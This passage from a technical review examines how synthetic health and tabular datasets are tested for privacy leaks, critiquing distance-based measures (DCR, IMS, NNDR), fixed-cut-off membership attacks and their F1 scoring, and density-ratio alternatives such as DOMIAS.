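The ratio is always between 0 and 1. If a synthetic record is 0.020 from its nearest training record and 0.025 from the next, the ratio is 0.8, and the synthetic record could resemble either person. If the next training record is 0.40 away, the ratio is 0.05, and the synthetic record clearly resembles one isolated person. The ratio is meant to give outliers extra protection, since the distance to the nearest record is 0.020 in both cases. The table passes if the 5th percentile of the ratio is at least as high for synthetic records as for holdout records.

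Even specialists can mix up whether a high or low ratio indicates a leak. Steier and colleagues explain that higher ratios mean better privacy, but a few sentences later they describe a higher ratio to the training set than to the holdout set as a sign of a leak. By their definition, the sign should be a lower ratio to the training set.

Identical match share (IMS) is the proportion of synthetic records that exactly match a training record. The table passes if this is no higher than the proportion of holdout records that do so:

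$$\frac{|\{s \in S : d(s, T) = 0\}|}{|S|} \;\le\; \frac{|\{h \in H : d(h, T) = 0\}|}{|H|}$$

The comparison with holdout records allows for common records, which even a good generator will reproduce by coincidence. In a table with exact incomes and dates, holdout records may never match a training record, so a single copy is enough to fail the test. But changing the copied income by one penny would be enough to pass. DCR is supposed to catch such small changes.

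### Who uses the tests

Ganev and De Cristofaro reviewed the public materials of twelve synthetic data companies to see how they protect privacy. Some companies measure the finished table, while others use filters that delete individual synthetic records. A similarity filter removes records that are too close to a training record, and an outlier filter removes records that are unusual compared with the training data.

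| Company | Offers differential privacy | Distance measures and filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gretel | Yes | Similarity filter, outlier filter |
| Tonic | Yes | DCR |
| MOSTLY AI | Yes, since November 2024 | IMS, DCR, NNDR |
| Hazy | Yes | DCR |
| Aindo | No | NNDR |
| DataCebo | No | IMS |
| Syntegra | No | IMS, DCR |
| YData | Yes | IMS, DCR |
| Synthesized | Yes | Similarity filter |
| Syntho | No | IMS, DCR, NNDR |
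| Replica Analytics | No | Similarity filter |
| Statice | Yes | DCR, as part of other risk measures |

Seven of the twelve companies use DCR, and all twelve use some check based on similarity. Five offer no differential privacy. In their 2026 paper, Ganev and De Cristofaro write that half of the leading companies rely only on similarity measures, a group that probably included MOSTLY AI before it added differential privacy. Eleven of the twelve claim that their products comply with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although there is no established standard for what makes a synthetic table compliant. One company called a table that passed the IMS, DCR and NNDR tests "truly anonymous".

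The survey covers what companies advertise, which may differ from what their customers do. Ganev also works for SAS, the software company that bought Hazy in November 2024, so he isn't a complete outsider. But the table is easy to check because it is based on public web pages and documents.

Researchers use the tests as well. Ganev and De Cristofaro list fifteen peer-reviewed papers that rely entirely on similarity measures or filters for privacy. They also point to six recent papers at leading machine learning conferences that use only DCR to support their privacy claims. The European Commission used similarity measures to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

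Authors do not always act on the result. *MoodAngels* (2025), which presents an AI system for psychiatric diagnosis, reports that 87% of its synthetic records were closer to the real data than to the test data, and gives 50% as the ideal. It dismisses the risk because the real data had already been "desensitized", and presents the closeness as a sign of realism. The 87% would be strong evidence of overfitting if the two sets were the same size, but it would be expected without overfitting if there were 87 training records for every 13 test records. Either way, the paper's argument depends on whether the earlier desensitising was good enough, which the score does not measure.

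Papers on new generators still use DCR in 2026, though some authors now qualify it. Achterberg and colleagues call it "a somewhat debatable measure for privacy risk" and describe it as a general check for overfitting. They advise simulating membership and attribute attacks before sharing sensitive data made with their generator.

In *TabKDE*, DCR is also part of the generator. The method repeatedly splits the training data in two, measures the distances between the halves, and uses them to decide how far synthetic records should vary from real ones. This is a sensible way to avoid near copies, but it makes a good DCR score less informative, because the generator was designed to produce the distances that the test measures.

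Faul, Spycher and colleagues (2026), in *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation*, use the comparison with random data and accept any table that scores above 0.1, a cut-off they twice say may be arbitrary. They tried six generators on each of three datasets, and all of them passed every time. The main dataset has records of 359 women who attended a hospital in Bern with menopausal symptoms, and the other two are public datasets on breast cancer and heart disease.

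The result sometimes depends on the cut-off. On the breast cancer data, four of the six generators scored 0.13 or 0.14 and would have failed at a cut-off of 0.2. Poor data also tends to score higher. On the Bern data, CTGAN had the highest score, 0.59, although its output differed markedly from the real records in every column. The more accurate generators scored about 0.3. Faul and colleagues recognise the problem with the cut-off and propose a statistical test that compares distances between real records with distances between real and synthetic ones.

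### Why the tests are popular

A DCR test needs only one synthetic table and the real data. The person running it doesn't have to retrain the generator, know how it works or have access to it. This suits a privacy officer who receives a finished table from another department or an outside supplier, as well as researchers who want to compare ten generators on a dozen datasets.

Similarity measures take much less computing time than membership attacks. Ganev and De Cristofaro ran three published membership attacks against a single outlier in a small census dataset. The attacks needed between 500 and 2,000 trained generators and took between 1 and 124 hours, depending on the attack and the type of generator. Running the similarity measures twice on the same data took less than a second.

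Attack simulations also require decisions that a distance test avoids, such as which columns the attacker knows, which are sensitive and what other resources the attacker has. Achterberg and colleagues say they chose DCR partly because they saw little point in making these decisions for public benchmark datasets, where the answers would have little bearing on other uses of the generator. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a hospital deciding whether to release a table can't avoid these decisions so easily, because it has actual patients and some idea of who might want to find them.

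Differential privacy, the main alternative, has its own drawbacks. Faul and colleagues say that strong protection usually requires so much noise that the data are no longer useful enough, so they prefer simple models that are less likely to overfit. Ganev and De Cristofaro observe that larger and better-funded companies are more likely to offer differential privacy, perhaps because building it into a product takes specialist knowledge.

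The result is also easy to explain. A hospital board can understand the claim that "No synthetic record is closer to a real patient than another real patient would be", but not a value of $\varepsilon$. Steier and colleagues describe DCR as "easily interpretable", although its many definitions make it harder to interpret than this suggests. Companies selling synthetic data can show a score next to each table as evidence that the product works. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that companies could hardly withdraw the scores, because customers would then have to trust that the data is private.

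The tests do catch some bad generators. SMOTE, an older method, creates each new record at a point between a real record and one of its neighbours. The results are realistic but close to the originals, and Li and colleagues cite work showing that real records can be reconstructed from them. SMOTE had the worst DCR result in Li and colleagues' comparison and the worst average DCR rank in both of Achterberg and colleagues' benchmarks, which covered 27 and 11 datasets. A data holder who ran any reasonable DCR test on SMOTE's output would have good reason to stop the release.

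It is disputed whether testing one table is enough. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that privacy depends on the process that produced the table, so a test should examine that process rather than the table alone. Synthetic data companies now often let customers query the generator and produce as many tables as they like. Each new table then needs its own test, and each test can leak information because it is computed from the training data. A single release is different because the public sees only that table. Even then, one table can't show whether a near copy of a person's record would have appeared if that person had not been in the training data, which is the question Houssiau and colleagues raise.

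### What an expert panel advised

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) describes similarity measures as the most common way to measure privacy in synthetic data, but its panel advised against using them alone.

Pilgram and colleagues invited twenty privacy experts, and thirteen took part. The organisers first wrote a critical report on existing measures, and specialists from six privacy and health regulators commented on it. The panel then scored a list of recommendations anonymously in three rounds, seeing the group's scores after each round. The process lasted from February to November 2024. The organisers declared a consensus only if the middle half of the scores spanned no more than one point on a five-point scale.

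The panel agreed on ten of the eleven recommendations, including that "stand-alone similarity metrics" should not be used to report privacy. It reasoned that a synthetic record similar to a training record does little harm if the training record is too ordinary to identify anybody, but may be dangerous if the training record could belong to only one person. The distance is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

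Even a match with an identifiable person doesn't always reveal something. A synthetic record might have the same age, sex and postcode as a real patient but a different diagnosis. An attacker who trusts the record would get the patient's diagnosis wrong, though the match may still suggest that the patient was in the training set. According to Pilgram and colleagues, no current measure has captured this kind of identification in synthetic data.

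Pilgram and colleagues also found that an attacker can identify members better by matching on some columns than on all of them. Most tests use every column, on the assumption that an attacker who knows everything is the worst case. The experiment used ten health datasets of 50,000 records and 20 columns each. The researchers trained a generator on 10,000 records and simulated an attacker who held another 10,000. The attacker labelled a person as a member if a synthetic record matched exactly on the chosen columns, and the researchers tried all 1,048,575 combinations of columns. The attacker's best F1 score was far lower with all 20 columns than with well-chosen subsets, because hardly any record matches on everything. The experiment used exact matches, so it applies most directly to IMS, but a distance over all columns could also hide a close match on a few of them.

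The recommendation still allows similarity measures as part of a test for membership or attribute disclosure, so a threshold attack with a properly scored result would be acceptable. The panel advises measuring what an attacker could learn from closeness instead of treating closeness itself as the risk. The panellists were technical specialists, recruited mainly through one journal and one conference on data privacy. They were well placed to judge whether the measures work, but the panel did not include patients or members of ethics committees, who might have different views on how much risk is acceptable.

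The Digital Health CRC, an Australian research centre, takes a similar position in an appendix to its framework for synthetic health data. It notes that no measure of privacy risk is universally accepted, that privacy and security researchers have serious concerns about similarity measures, and that a good result on one measure does not rule out problems on another.

### Medicines regulators and data protection authorities

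*A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* (Guitart, 2026) proposes a standard set of evidence that drug companies would give regulators when they use synthetic patients in a submission, for instance as a comparison group in a rare-disease trial. For privacy, Guitart still recommends the distance measures DCR and NNDR, together with simulated membership attacks and tests of whether an attacker could infer sensitive details. Because it includes simulated attacks, the proposal conflicts less with the expert panel than it first appears to.

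The proposal is less clear about what would count as a pass. Guitart mentions a disclosure risk below 9%, a figure that Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency have suggested for some uses. That figure is a probability, so it can't be compared directly with a distance. If a company reported a DCR of 0.2 and an NNDR of 0.6, no one could tell from those numbers whether the risk was below 9%.

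Medicines regulators differ on privacy, according to Guitart. A scorecard from the US Food and Drug Administration includes formal privacy measures among its criteria. In the UK, sources associated with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency give more weight to how faithful the data are, with restricted access to control the privacy risk. A DCR test matters less when access is restricted, because fewer people can attempt an attack. Guitart knows of no drug or medical device registered mainly on the basis of synthetic data, so nobody has yet tested either approach in a major approval.

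For data protection authorities, the issue is whether a synthetic table is anonymous, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, adopted the latest EU guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), as a draft on 7 July 2026. The public consultation was due to run until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person.

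The draft treats identifiability as relative, in line with a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. As the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A synthetic cancer table might therefore be anonymous when a student holds it and personal data when the holder is an insurer with detailed files on local patients. A DCR test takes no account of the recipient, so it would give the same result for both, and a pass could be at most one piece of evidence for anonymity.

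The final guidelines are meant to replace a 2014 opinion that judged anonymisation by three risks: singling out one person's record, linking records about the same person, and inferring details about someone. In their 2026 paper, Ganev and De Cristofaro match each risk with a type of attack on generators and treat a successful attack as evidence that the risk remains. They conclude that similarity measures are unlikely to meet the legal standard, but that differential privacy can in suitable circumstances. This is the view of two computer scientists and has no legal force. They also note that regulators have taken an interest in synthetic data but have not issued specific guidance on it. Companies that cite a passed DCR test as proof of anonymity are therefore relying on their own reading of the law.

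## What fixed cut-offs have reported for synthetic health data

Health researchers often run the threshold attack on their own synthetic data, with held-back patients as the non-members, and report the result as a measure of risk. Perkonoja, Auranen and Virta (2023), in *Methods for generating and evaluating synthetic longitudinal patient data*, found that 19 (53%) of the studies they reviewed considered privacy. In some of these, a patient counted as re-identified if the Euclidean distance to a synthetic record fell below a preset value. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* also uses a Euclidean cut-off.

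### Cancer registry records

Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, tested eight generators on records from SEER, a US cancer registry programme. The largest dataset covered 169,801 breast cancer patients. One version had eight columns with few categories each, and another had about 40 columns, some with more than 100 categories. The simulated attacker tested 1,000 patients from the training set and 1,000 others, using Hamming distance and a range of cut-offs.

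On the eight-column version, precision was about 0.5 at every cut-off, which is no better than guessing. Recall was around 0.9 for most generators even at the smallest cut-offs, but the attacker also flagged about 90% of the patients who were not in the training set. It is therefore misleading to conclude, as Goncalves and colleagues do, that an attacker could identify 90% of the training patients. For one generator, a mixture model called MPoM, a cut-off of 0.1 gave a precision of 0.499 and a recall of 0.990, meaning the attacker flagged 990 members and about 994 non-members. The cut-off appears to be a share of columns, in which case 0.1 allows no mismatches in an eight-column table. With so few possible combinations of values, almost every patient has an exact match in the synthetic data, whether or not they were in the training set.

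In the 40-column version, by contrast, about 90% of the attacker's claims of membership were correct for one generator, MICE-DT, when the attacker accepted only exact matches. Goncalves and colleagues warn that a cautious attacker could succeed in this case. At a cut-off of 0.2, the attack on the same generator had a precision of 0.502 and a recall of 0.996, so the leak was no longer visible.

A precision of 1.000 can also mean very little. At the same cut-off, the attack on a GAN called MC-MedGAN found two of the 1,000 members and flagged nobody else. Two correct guesses out of two would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and this GAN's output was too poor to be of much use.

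Goncalves and colleagues conclude that a few of the methods, particularly MPoM and another statistical model, CLGP, produce realistic data without significant leakage. Precision for both was about 0.50 at the 0.2 cut-off, but that cut-off flagged nearly everyone, so precision could hardly have been much higher or lower.

### A score that allows for guessing

Most such tests use equal numbers of members and non-members. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022) argue in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data* that this gives the wrong F1 score. If a training set holds $n$ people from a population of $N$, and an attacker picks people from that population at random, a share $t = n/N$ of them will be members, so the test should use the same share.

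They also compare the attack with the simplest alternative, which is to accuse everyone. That strategy has a recall of 1 and a precision of $t$, so its F1 score is

$$F_{\max} = \frac{2t}{1+t}$$

This is 0.67 when half the people are members but only 0.18 when a tenth are. The relative score is

$$M = \frac{F_1 - F_{\max}}{1 - F_{\max}}$$

The score is 0 for an attack that does no better than labelling everyone a member, and 1 for a perfect attack. El Emam and colleagues treat values up to 0.2 as acceptable.

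They tested this on four datasets, treating each as a whole population. From each they drew training sets of 5,000, 15,000 and 25,000 people and trained two generators, CTGAN (a GAN for tables) and a series of decision trees that produces one column at a time. The attacker tested 1,000 people and flagged anyone whose record differed from some synthetic record in at most five columns. The table below gives the results for the decision trees with the largest training sets. Its last column is calculated from the published F1 scores and population shares.

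| Population | Columns | Share in training set | F1, accusing everyone | F1, attack | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario COVID-19 cases | 6 | 0.276 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| Washington state hospital discharges | 17 | 0.194 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Canadian Community Health Survey | 15 | 0.196 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Nexoid COVID-19 survey | 17 | 0.500 | 0.67 | 0.57 | −0.30 |

All values of $M$ were below the limit, including those for CTGAN and the smaller training sets. But the Ontario result was inevitable because, with six columns and a cut-off of five, the attacker flags anyone who shares at least one value, such as their sex, with any synthetic record. This includes everyone, so $M$ would be about zero even if the generator had copied every patient exactly.

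The Washington result is the most informative. The attacker's F1 score of 0.46 means that at least 30% of its accusations were correct, compared with 19% for accusing people at random. The synthetic data therefore leaked information about membership, and $M$ was just under the limit.

El Emam and colleagues then applied the measure to seven cancer trials, using similar trials as the population. $M$ ranged from −1.42 to 0.052, and they judged the risk acceptable for all seven. They interpret a negative value to mean that the synthetic data make the attacker less successful. The lowest value came from a trial with 773 patients in a population of 1,310 and corresponds to an F1 score of about 0.38. An attacker could get that score by naming 28% of the population at random as trial patients, or by correctly naming 179 trial patients and nobody else.

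The authors acknowledge that they report average performance, not the worst case. They worked at Replica Analytics, a synthetic data company that partly funded the study.

### Where the limit of 0.2 came from

El Emam and colleagues credit the limit to Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, but that paper applied it to a different score. Mendelevitch and Lesh trained a generator on half of a dataset and used the other half as non-members. They widened the Hamming cut-off until the attack found at least half of the members, then rescaled the precision at that point to run from 0 to 1. They considered a score below 0.2 very low risk. If guessing scores 0 on this scale, a score of 0.2 corresponds to a precision of 60%.

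The same number means something different for $M$, which also depends on recall. Suppose half the records in a test are members, and an attacker identifies half of those members with no false accusations. The attacker gets the highest possible score on the original measure. But the F1 score is 0.67, the same as for calling every record a member, so $M$ is 0.

El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, used the relative score and the 0.2 limit in a study of how many synthetic datasets researchers need to reproduce a statistical result. They recommend releasing ten, so they checked whether releasing several raises the membership risk. The results for the decision-tree generator were as follows:

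| Data | People in training set | Population | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer trial | 1,420 | 1,365,135 | 0.0035 |
| Danish colorectal cancer database | 2,625 | 30,000 | 0.080 |
| Canadian Community Health Survey | 903 | 35.44 million | 0.0055 |

They concluded that the risk was low for every dataset and both generators. The limit of 0.2 must apply to $M$, because the ordinary F1 score for the Danish data works out at about 0.23, which would exceed it.

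Pooling up to 20 synthetic datasets also left the risk unchanged. That is surprising, because extra records can only bring the nearest one closer. The attack may already have been flagging nearly everyone it could with a single dataset, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether releasing ten datasets is safe.

### A cut-off of 0.2 on patient time series

*Comparative assessment of synthetic time series generation approaches in healthcare* (Isasa, Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) applies a cut-off of 0.2 to the cosine distance between two records, not to a score. The simulated attacker knows between 10% and 50% of the original data and counts a patient as disclosed if any synthetic record lies within 0.2 of that patient's real record. Isasa and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.2, and they say future work should try other thresholds.

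How strict this cut-off is depends on how the data are scaled. On unscaled readings, almost anybody would fall within it. For example, blood pressures of 120/80 and 90/50 mean very different things to a doctor, but the cosine distance between them is only 0.003.

The study used three datasets: 950 treadmill tests, 48 hours of readings from each of 674 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, and heart rates from 16 people who wore smartwatches for five months. It compared two GANs and scored the attack by precision.

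The attack's precision against one GAN was about 0.7 on the treadmill data, and that GAN gave no protection on the intensive-care data. The other GAN protected the intensive-care data better when the attacker knew little, but precision rose sharply when the attacker knew 40% or 50% of the records. The description of the attack does not include the share of members among the records tested, so it is unclear how much better 0.7 is than guessing.

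For the smartwatch data, precision was zero in every test, and Isasa and colleagues describe the synthetic data as private. But the data from one of the three methods they compared can't have been private, because that method generates only the background details, such as age and height, and attaches them to real time series. Anyone who had a copy of a participant's heart-rate readings could have looked them up in the resulting dataset. The attack had zero precision even on this dataset, so it was weak. Isasa and colleagues suggest that having only 16 people made matches less likely.

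### What the F1 score hides

An F1 score depends heavily on how many people the attacker accuses. Suppose an attacker tests 100 members and 100 non-members (the counts are invented):

| Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.095 | −1.71 |

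Flagging everyone as a member gets the best F1 score, although it requires no synthetic data and reveals nothing. The attacker who flags 60 members and 40 non-members has learned something but scores lower. The attacker who flags five members and nobody else has by far the worst score, yet exposes five people. Random guessing would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

A limit on F1 or $M$ can therefore allow serious leaks. In a very large population, accusing everyone gives an F1 score near zero, so an $M$ of 0.2 is roughly an F1 score of 0.2. An attacker who makes no false accusations can name up to 11% of the members within that limit, or about 160 of the 1,420 patients in the colon cancer trial. If half the people in the test are members, the attacker could name 58% of the members under the same limit on $M$.

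The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues set a different limit, treating an F1 score of 0.5 or less as acceptably low. A relative score above its own limit matters only if the F1 score is also above 0.5. An attacker could therefore identify a third of the members with certainty and still be within the limit. Under the panel's framework, the calculation is meaningful only if accusing everyone would give a low F1 score. This rules out the usual test, in which half the records are members and accusing everyone scores 0.67.

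### Replacing the cut-off with a probability

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, avoid choosing a distance cut-off in advance. Their main method is for data holders, who know which records were in the training set. It works as follows:

1. Measure the Gower distance from each member and non-member to the nearest synthetic record.
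2. Use 70% of these distances to draw two smooth curves, one for members and one for non-members. A kernel density estimator does this by placing a small bump at each observed distance and adding the bumps together. The height of the curve shows how common that distance is.
3. For each remaining record, read the height of both curves at its distance $d$ and calculate

$$P(\text{member} \mid d) = \frac{f_{\text{member}}(d)}{f_{\text{member}}(d) + f_{\text{non-member}}(d)}$$

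If the curve for members has a height of 9 at some distance and the curve for non-members has a height of 3, the probability of membership at that distance is 9/12, or 75%. This assumes that half of the people tested are members. If only 10% were, the same heights would give a probability of 25%.

Pathak and colleagues call a record a member if its probability of membership is at least 50%. When that probability falls steadily with distance, as it did in their Texas hospital data, this rule is the same as a distance cut-off where the two curves cross. The method therefore finds the best cut-off from the data, but it still uses only one distance for each person.

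They also propose a version for attackers, who don't know which records are members. It labels the closer records as "supposed members", fits the curves to those labels, and produces a probability that always falls as distance increases, so it ranks people in the same order as the plain distance. At large cut-offs, its F1 score was higher than that of the ordinary threshold attack, but it was approaching 0.67, the score from labelling everyone a member.

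The experiments covered four datasets: MIMIC-IV hospital records, the UK's 2011 census, hospital stays in Texas in 2006 (Texas-100X), and the Nexoid COVID-19 survey. Pathak and colleagues trained six generators on each: three GANs (CTGAN, ADS-GAN and the differentially private DPGAN), a diffusion model (TabDDPM), a variational autoencoder (TVAE), and a Bayesian network. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

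| Data | CTGAN | ADS-GAN | DPGAN | TabDDPM | TVAE | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 75.6% | 73.7% | 59.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% | 68.3% |
| UK census | 50.1% | 49.9% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Texas-100X | 84.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Nexoid | 50.8% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 51.6% | 53.8% | 58.5% |

The F1 scores illustrate the problem in the invented example, because ranking the generators by F1 would put two of them in the wrong order. On the census data, the attack on TabDDPM was no better than guessing but had the highest F1 score of the six, 0.633, because it flagged about 86% of both members and non-members. The attack on DPGAN had the lowest, 0.274, but its accuracy and F1 score together imply that it flagged about 16% of members and fewer than one in 1,000 non-members.

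### Why some of the accuracies are so high

An accuracy of 97.5% would mean that the Bayesian network exposed nearly everyone in a training set of more than 460,000 people, which is hard to believe. When Chen and colleagues attacked GANs, distance revealed almost nothing about membership once the training set reached 20,000 records, and a Bayesian network mainly stores how columns depend on one another.

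The way the records were split might explain it. Pathak and colleagues say they divided each dataset into two equal parts, one for training and one for non-members, but they don't say whether the split was random. They did randomise which distances they used to fit the curves, but only after training the generators. The Texas data come from 441 hospitals. If the file was sorted by hospital or date, the two halves would contain different kinds of patients. Synthetic records would then be closer to the training half even if the generator had not memorised any patient's record, and the attack would be detecting differences in hospital or date instead of membership.

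The census result for DPGAN also suggests that something other than membership may have affected the result. If $\delta$ is negligible, differential privacy allows a test to find 16% of members while flagging fewer than one in 1,000 non-members only when $\varepsilon$ is at least 5. Either the guarantee was loose, the software was faulty, or the members and non-members differed in some other way.

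Some evidence does not support the split as the explanation. TabDDPM was trained on the same half of the Texas data, and the attack on it did no better than guessing. For MIMIC-IV, an appendix describes a random draw of 351,231 training records from about 430,000. This conflicts with the account of two equal halves, but if the appendix is correct, the high accuracies for that dataset are more likely to reflect real leakage. Repeating the Texas experiment with shuffled records would show whether the split explains the results there.

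Pathak and colleagues also report leaks in data where the average accuracy was at chance. For the census data from TVAE, they say the attack finds at least 10% of members at a false positive rate of one in a million. The test had only about 85,000 non-members, so the lowest nonzero rate it could measure was about 12 in a million. They also found that the distances of members and non-members in this dataset were statistically indistinguishable, which could not be true if the attack could identify a tenth of the members almost without error.

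### Safe data or a weak attack

A high score is good evidence of a leak if the members and non-members differ only in whether they were in the training set. A low score is harder to interpret because, as Pathak and colleagues acknowledge, it can mean either that the data are safe or that the attack is too weak to find a leak. Yao and colleagues found that stronger attacks can succeed against data that passed distance tests.

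One way to check an attack is to run it on data that certainly leak. In *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026) recalculate each of their measures with the real training data in place of the synthetic table, which they call a "worst-case memorization baseline". If an attack scores no better on the real records than on the synthetic ones, a low score on the synthetic records is not evidence that they are safe. The Ontario COVID-19 test would have failed this check, because with six columns and a cut-off of five it flags everyone whether the table is real or synthetic.

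## Why a distance cut-off flags typical records and misses outliers

A distance attack can miss a leak partly because it applies the same cut-off to everyone. People with common characteristics have synthetic records close to them whether or not they were in the training set, while people with rare characteristics may have none close by even if they were. This is why, in the four-column example, A, a non-member, was nearer to the synthetic table than B, a member. The same effect occurs with any fixed cut-off, and a short calculation shows how large it can be.

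### From distance to density

A generator's density at a point $x$, written $p_G(x)$, measures how thickly it places synthetic records around $x$. The chance that a single synthetic record lands in a small region is roughly the density there multiplied by the region's volume. For an attacker with cut-off $t$, the region that matters is the ball of radius $t$ around the target. If the ball has volume $V$, one synthetic record misses it with probability $1 - p_G(x)V$, and all $m$ records in the table miss it with probability

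$$(1 - p_G(x)V)^m \approx e^{-m\,p_G(x)\,V}$$

The attacker flags the target as a member if at least one record lands in the ball, so

$$P(\text{flag}) \approx 1 - e^{-m\,p_G(x)\,V}$$

This assumes that the generator draws records independently and that the density is roughly constant within the ball.

$m$ and $V$ are the same for every target, so only the density differs from person to person. A cut-off on distance is therefore a cut-off on density. Any good generator has a high density wherever real people are common, because it is built to imitate the population. Training on a particular record may raise the density near that record a little more, but the attacker observes only the total density.

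Van Breugel and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on synthetic data, including the Monte Carlo count and the plain nearest-record distance, implicitly rely only on the density of the synthetic data. A peak in that density may come from a memorised record or from a real cluster of similar people, and one can't tell which from the synthetic table alone.

### A typical person and an outlier

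Suppose the only column is a blood test result that follows a bell curve, scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The data holder publishes 1,000 synthetic records and the attacker uses a cut-off of 0.01. The ball is then an interval of width 0.02, and $mV$ is 20.

A typical person has a result near the average, where the population's density is about 0.4. An outlier has a result of about 3.7, where the density is 0.0005. Only about one person in 4,000 is that far from the average. If neither person was in the training set and the generator matches the population, the chances of a flag are

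$$\text{typical: } 1 - e^{-20 \times 0.4} = 99.97\% \qquad \text{outlier: } 1 - e^{-20 \times 0.0005} = 1.0\%$$

Suppose the outlier was in the training set, and that this raised the generator's density there 20-fold, to 0.01. The chance of a flag rises to $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or 18%. If training on the typical person added the same amount of density, 0.0095, the total there would be 0.4095 and the chance of a flag would still be 99.97%.

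A flag on the outlier is strong evidence of membership, because it is about 18 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The probability that a flagged outlier is a member is 95% if half of the people in question are members, and 67% if only a tenth are. A flag on the typical person leaves the probability unchanged, at 50% or 10%.

A flag on an outlier is strong evidence of membership, but it is rare because the attacker misses 82% of the outliers who were in the training set. The few correct flags on outliers are far outnumbered by worthless flags on typical people. Suppose the attacker tests 990 typical people and 10 outliers, and half of each group are members. The attacker flags nearly all of the typical people and about one outlier, so precision is about 50% and the attack looks no better than guessing.

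Changing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. The table gives the chance that a record is flagged at three cut-offs, assuming the extra density from training extends across the whole interval.

| Cut-off | Typical non-member | Typical member | Outlier non-member | Outlier member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.7% | 7.9% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 86% |

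A cut-off of 0.1 would work well if the attacker used it only on outliers, but it flags every typical person. At 0.0001, the attacker flags far fewer typical people but finds only one in 500 of the outliers who were members. No cut-off works for the typical person, because training raised the density around such a person by only 2.4%.

The AUC has the same weakness even though it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Under the same assumptions, when a typical non-member is paired with an outlier member, the non-member is closer to the synthetic data about 98% of the time, and ranking by distance then wrongly puts the non-member first.

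### Dividing by the population's density

Van Breugel and colleagues propose to compare the generator's density with the density one would expect without any leak. Their attack, DOMIAS, scores each target by

$$\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

where $p_R$ is the density of the real population. The attacker estimates $p_G$ from the synthetic table and $p_R$ from reference data, divides one by the other, and calls the targets with the highest ratios members. In the blood test example, the ratio is 1 for both non-members, about 1.02 for the typical member and 20 for the outlier member. The outlier moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

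A formal model of local overfitting shows why the ratio singles out outliers. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, describe an overfitted generator as one that follows the population's density but adds a small bump around every training record. Each bump contains the same amount of probability. Ignoring the small amount of density that the generator must remove elsewhere to make room, the ratio at a training record is

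$$\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)} \approx 1 + \frac{\text{height of the bump}}{p_R(x)}$$

The same bump gives a larger ratio where there are fewer people. But real generators may not add equal bumps. Chen and colleagues note that GANs fail to reproduce some kinds of training records at all. If a generator never produces anything like an outlier, there are no synthetic records near it to reveal that person's membership.

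Ward and colleagues also criticise DOMIAS for testing the wrong hypothesis. A high ratio shows that the generator produces too many records around the target, but the target may not be the reason. If a generator makes too many 80-year-olds, every 80-year-old gets a high ratio, including those not in the training set. Their alternative adds the target to the reference data and measures how much more likely the nearby synthetic records then become. But by their own approximation, this score is also high for anyone with many synthetic records and few reference records nearby. The score uses several synthetic records, but it doesn't fully separate memorisation from a generator's general inaccuracy.

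### Why the choice of units affects density but not the ratio

Density is also a flawed measure of membership because it depends on how the data holder or attacker expresses the data. Suppose a table records hospital bills, and two patients have bills of \$1,000 and \$20,000. The attacker can measure distance in dollars or, as analysts often do with money, on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal percentage differences. The results below assume 1,000 synthetic records and use invented densities.

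| | Bill of \$1,000 | Bill of \$20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Density per dollar | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Chance of a flag with a cut-off of \$50 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| Density per unit of log bill | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a flag with a cut-off of 0.005 log units | 63% | 86% |

When bills are measured in dollars, the patient with the smaller bill looks more like a member, but on the logarithmic scale the patient with the larger bill does, even though the patients and the synthetic data are the same.

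The ratio avoids this problem, and van Breugel and colleagues give a short proof. Let $g$ be an invertible change of representation, such as taking logarithms. It stretches a small interval around $x$ by a factor of $|g'(x)|$. The interval still contains the same records, so the probability is the same but covers a different width, and the density falls by that factor. With several columns, the factor is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian matrix, $|J(x)|$, which measures how much $g$ stretches volumes near $x$. Both densities change by the same factor, so it cancels:

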